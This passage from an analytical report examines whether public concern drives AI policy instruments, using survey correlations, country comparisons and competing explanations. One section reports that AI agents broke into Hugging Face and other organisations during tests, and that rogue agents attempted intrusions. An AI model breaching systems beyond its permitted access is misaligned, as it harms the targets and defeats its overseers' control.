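The products add up to 129. The squared differences add up to 1,110 for instruments and 197 for concern. The correlation coefficient *r*, which runs from −1 to 1, is therefore:

*r* = 129 / √(1,110 × 197) = 0.28

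This is a weak positive correlation, and four points are too few to tell whether it is real. With four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers, *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so a result at least as far from zero as 0.28 would occur 72% of the time. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, *r* would have to be above 0.95 or below −0.95.

Small changes to the data also reverse the result.

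| Version of the test | *r* |
|---|---|
| 2021–2024, as above | 0.28 |
| With 25 more instruments in 2024, in case of late entry | 0.59 |
| Without 2021 | −0.54 |
| 2021–2023 only | 0.49 |
| 2021–2023, using AI-GED's December 2023 edition | −0.73 |
| 2022–2024, using Ipsos's international figures for nervousness | −0.48 |
| Instruments of 2022–2024 against Pew's figure from the year before | −0.998 |

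If concern leads to new instruments, it should take some time, so the last version is arguably the most sensible. It gives an almost perfect negative correlation, but from only three points. That is too few to conclude that concern prevents AI policy, and a strong positive correlation from so few points would be no more reliable.

The stock of instruments correlates much more strongly with American concern over the same four years, at 0.90, but a count of all documents ever issued can only rise, so it will correlate with anything else that tends to rise. A child's age, for example, correlates with the stock at 0.998 and with Pew's figures at 0.89. With only four data points, even a correlation of 0.90 is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

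US state laws are a fairer comparison for a survey of Americans. By Stanford's count, they increased from 49 in 2023 to 150 in 2025, while the share of concerned adults slipped from 52% to 50%. Among adults under 30 that share rose from 42% to 47%, a small change compared with the threefold increase in laws. Legislatures may plausibly still have been responding to the 2023 jump in concern, since a bill can take a year or more to pass, but the same delay would also fit a response to ChatGPT itself.

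### The peak before the polls began

AI-GED's busiest years, 2018 and 2019, came before Pew first asked its question in 2021 and Ipsos began its annual survey in 2022. For *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), Kelley, Moessner and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries and found that many expected AI to affect society significantly. Worry was one of four main themes in people's feelings about AI, but a single survey can't show whether worry was rising.

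If concern in 2019 was no higher than the 37% Pew found in 2021, issuers published more instruments when fewer people were worried. The 2019 level is a guess, and old inventories of ethics guidelines exaggerate the peak in publication. Still, issuers produced 248 instruments in 2018 and 2019, so they evidently did not need concern to be as high as it has been since 2023.

A government could publish an AI strategy without being worried about AI, and many governments were pursuing economic growth in those years. *Building an AI World* (2018), by the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, noted that governments had never before released national plans to develop the same technology almost simultaneously. Some plans dealt only with research or business uses, while others also covered ethical standards. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) defined an AI strategy as a document that aims to support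 AI's development while maximising its benefits for society.

### A comparison of eleven countries

If concern drives policymaking, countries whose people are more worried should have more instruments. The Igarapé Institute's text gives instrument totals for 11 of the 25 countries in Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025).

| Country | Instruments to the end of 2024 | More concerned than excited, 2025 | Have heard a lot about AI, 2025 |
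|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 131 | 50% | 47% |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 39% | 41% |
| Germany | 33 | 29% | 51% |
| France | 28 | 35% | 52% |
| Australia | 26 | 49% | 44% |
| India | 25 | 19% | 14% |
| Italy | 9 | 50% | 45% |
| Israel | 8 | 21% | 36% |
| Mexico | 6 | 35% | 19% |
| Brazil | 5 | 48% | 22% |
| Nigeria | 3 | 24% | 17% |

Across 11 countries, the correlation between the number of instruments and concern is 0.36, below the 0.60 needed for statistical significance at the 5% level. Without the United States, it drops to 0.02. Concern is about as high in Italy and Brazil as in the United States, but the two countries have only 14 instruments combined.

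The number of instruments correlates more closely with how many people have heard a lot about AI (0.45, or 0.52 without the United States), though neither correlation is significant at the 5% level. Awareness may just reflect wealth. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between awareness and GDP per person across all 25 countries. Rich countries have larger civil services, more AI companies and better-informed populations, so they could have more instruments whether or not their people are worried.

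The comparison has other weaknesses. Pew carried out the survey in 2025, after the instruments were issued. New rules might also reassure people, which would hide any effect of concern on rules. The 11 countries are those the institute chose to mention, not a random sample.

Binding laws are no more clearly linked to public concern. South Korea, Japan and Italy all passed national AI laws between December 2024 and September 2025. In Pew's 2025 survey, 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI, the lowest share of any country, compared with 28% in Japan and 50% in Italy. The United States tied with Italy for the highest share but had no comparable federal law.

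### Events that came before pledges

The order of events supports the claim better than the correlations do. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, experts published their letter in March 2023 and their statement in May, and the White House obtained its first company commitments that July. The Bletchley Declaration followed in November. Few AI-related witnesses appeared at US congressional hearings from 2020 to 2022, but the number surged in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026).

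However, some instruments from that year look like responses but were already under way. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, but work on it began with an advisory group in 2019. NIST published its risk management framework two months after ChatGPT's release, too soon to have written it from scratch in response. The Igarapé Institute says the increase since 2021 is likely linked to ChatGPT and similar products, but OpenAI released ChatGPT a month before the end of 2022, so almost all of the 101 instruments from 2022 must predate it.

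The second sequence began in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of about 1,200 agents took part. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. The UN declaration came about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack, followed by the White House accord a week later and the Paris call in November.

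BetaKit links the Paris call to rogue agents' attempts, some successful, to hack businesses and governments, which it says had made political and industry leaders more concerned. The article also mentions rapid progress in mathematics and more capable systems, so it doesn't separate fear of an incident from a reaction to new abilities. AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had also been calling for similar measures.

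The intrusions probably influenced the pledges, because the content of the pledges changed to match. The New Delhi commitments of February 2026 covered usage statistics and multilingual tests, whereas after the summer companies promised internal controls, early warnings and ways to shut systems down. The number of pledges is weaker evidence, because governments had held AI summits regularly since 2023 and companies often made pledges at them, so a new pledge was likely in 2026 even without an attack.

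It is also unclear whether public concern played any part. Pew's latest survey ended in June, and leaders could have been reacting to the attack itself rather than to voters. A company that learns its own agents have broken into another business has reasons to act regardless of public opinion.

### Rules loosened while concern stayed high

The share of Americans concerned about AI was 51% in August 2024 and 50% in June 2025. Between those surveys, the Trump administration repealed President Biden's executive order on AI. In December 2025, Trump issued an order aimed at limiting state AI laws. A steady level of concern can't explain why federal policy became stricter in 2023 and looser in 2025, but the change of government explains it much better.

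Americans' trust in their government to regulate AI also divides along party lines. Poushter and colleagues found that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. A president may therefore face little pressure from supporters to keep rules that an opponent wrote.

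The EU postponed its obligations for high-risk AI in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. In all nine EU countries in Pew's 2025 survey, more people were mainly concerned about AI than mainly excited, although in most of these countries the largest group felt both equally. Colorado repealed and replaced its AI Act in 2026. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause training in February 2026, citing competition.

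These cases show that other pressures can outweigh a worried majority, especially if voters consider AI less important than other issues. Concern may still have some effect. Rules might have become even looser without it, and the US Senate dropped the proposed ban on state AI regulation in 2025.

### Investment and economic rivalry

The Igarapé Institute also suggests that private investment helps explain the interest in AI policy. Annual investment in AI companies grew from $6 billion in 2013 to $67 billion in 2020, and the number of instruments grew over the same period. But investment peaked at about $132 billion in 2021, the year with the fewest new instruments since 2017. By 2023 it had fallen to about $85 billion, while the number of instruments had risen to 98. Investment may have a delayed effect, but the data from these few years support it as an explanation no better than they support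 concern.

The evidence for economic rivalry is stronger because governments state it as a goal. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) codes the goals, approaches and principles of 74 national strategies. Of these, 71 include support for national AI research and 68 include ethical AI use. The strategies differ much more on human rights, public participation and inclusion. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt ethical language without acting on it.

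That mix suggests that concern affects the wording of many strategies more than the decision to write one. *Looking through a policy window* reaches a similar conclusion about US federal policy, where advocates of AI ethics have drawn attention to social risks but officials have added those risks to a traditional innovation strategy. National strategies and government programmes make up 53% of AI-GED, so a motive that explains them would explain much of the total.

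Rivalry can also work against new rules. In 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI action plan should include and received more than 10,000 responses. According to The Conference Board's *Future of AI Policy*, the strategic importance of US leadership was a common theme among key respondents, which included technology companies, trade associations, researchers and state governments.

*How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* (2026) argues that the United States, China and the EU also differ because of deeper beliefs about national identity and government's role in technology. These beliefs may help explain why the three choose different rules, but they explain sudden changes in numbers less well because they usually change slowly.

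### Imitation between governments

Governments may write AI policies because other governments have done so, which political scientists call policy diffusion. The spread of national AI strategies fits this idea. Faveri and Bhasin count 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by 2022 and 95 by 2025, with another 30 strategies in progress.

These totals imply about 12 new countries a year from 2017 to 2020, between nine and ten a year in 2021 and 2022, and nine a year from 2023 to 2025. The pace did not visibly change when concern jumped in 2023. The early figure is uncertain because the 2021 AI Index, using its own definition, counted only a little over 30 countries and regions by December 2020. The totals also exclude updated strategies, since each country counts only once.

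There is direct evidence of contact between policymakers. Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* describes "cross-pollination" through conferences, informal calls, standards bodies and international networks. Members of the US Congress, for example, have spoken with one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the EU AI Act. Lobbyists also promote the same approaches in several countries. Gasser also mentions a "race to AI regulation", in which a government might write rules to influence those of other countries.

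Similar documents don't prove imitation, however, because governments can arrive at the same policy independently or respond to the same outside pressure, as Faveri and Bhasin point out. If France and Japan both published an AI plan in the same year, one might have copied the other, or both might have reacted to a breakthrough in the United States. The study found that African countries' strategies match their regional strategy most closely, but it did not test whether the regional document caused the similarity.

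### Companies anticipating law

Companies may also write policies because they expect a law. The best evidence is the compliance framework that Anthropic published shortly before California's SB 53 took effect. A related explanation is that companies respond to deadlines, which fits the burst of frontier safety frameworks around the Paris summit of February 2025.

This can explain only a small part of the total, because companies and their alliances issued 78 of AI-GED's 734 instruments. Companies may have more influence through government policy. Industry supplied 37% of the 102 AI-related witnesses in Congress in 2025, more than any other group, according to Stanford HAI. Some of those witnesses may have argued for weaker rules, so their presence doesn't show which way they pushed.

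### Studies of influence on policymakers

The most direct statistical test of public influence is Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024). He collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He tested whether more attention from one group predicted more from another, after allowing for each group's own trend.

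| Framing of AI | Effect of more public tweets on Congress's tweets that week | Clear statistical evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | +22% | Yes |
| Innovation | +20% | Yes |
| Ethics | +13% | No |
| Competition with other countries | +4% | No |

The percentages are for an increase of one standard deviation in the number of public tweets, which is a typical variation. For all messages, this meant about 1.5 more tweets from Congress a week. The effect of Congress's tweets on the public's was only 2%. A second model, which allowed for delayed effects among the public, Congress and the newspaper, gave a similar result. Public attention explained 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI.

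Schiff's results suggest that public attention to AI can lead politicians to pay attention to it too, but not that public worry makes them regulate it. The share of Congress's AI tweets that discussed ethics rose from almost none to about half over the period. Yet only about 5% of the public tweets mentioned ethical issues, so much of politicians' interest in ethics probably came from elsewhere. People who tweet with #AI are also unlikely to represent the public, and politicians who tweet about AI may not legislate on it. Schiff cautions that his models can't fully establish cause, and the data end before ChatGPT's release.

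Experts may find it easier to get legislators' attention. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a field experiment in which expert information raised US state legislators' engagement with AI policy by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, compared with a control group. An ethical framing worked as well as an economic one. Random assignment makes this the strongest causal evidence here, but engagement does not show that a legislator supported a bill or that the bill passed.

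Few people reply when governments ask for public comments. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States, which received 510, 73 and 326 responses respectively. Academics supplied more than half of Colombia's. The paper found that officials did not appear responsive to the comments, and it found no sign that the consultations led public concern to influence policy, as they were supposed to. Three consultations are a small sample, however, and officials could follow opinion polls while ignoring written comments.

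### Data that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different patterns, which researchers could test with better data.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | New rules follow where concern rose most | The same survey questions every year in each country, including how important AI is compared with other issues |
| New capabilities or incidents | New instruments appear in many countries soon after an event | The month when work on each instrument began |
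| Economic rivalry | Funding and strategies follow rivals' announcements or investment | Each instrument's main purpose, and yearly investment by country |
| Imitation | A country acts after its neighbours or partners do | Adoption dates and measures of contact between governments |
| Anticipation of law | Companies publish after legislators introduce a bill that would affect them | Dates of bills and company policies, and where each company operates |

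A researcher would need data on many countries over many years to test whether a country issues more instruments after concern rises there, compared with other countries in the same year. Comparing countries within a year would remove the effect of events that reached all of them equally, such as the release of ChatGPT. Laws, spending programmes and company pledges would need separate tests because they probably have different causes.

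AI-GED is too small to test whether new instruments follow concern. It has 276 instruments from 2022 to 2024, when Ipsos was surveying about 30 countries a year. Even if all 276 came from those countries, the average would be only about three per country per year.

US states are a better place to start because legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025, about 24 per state, and the same new models and federal policy affect all 50. If pollsters asked Pew's question in every state each year, researchers could test whether bills follow local concern, laws in neighbouring states, or the presence of AI companies. They would also need to separate bills that restrict AI from bills that protect it.
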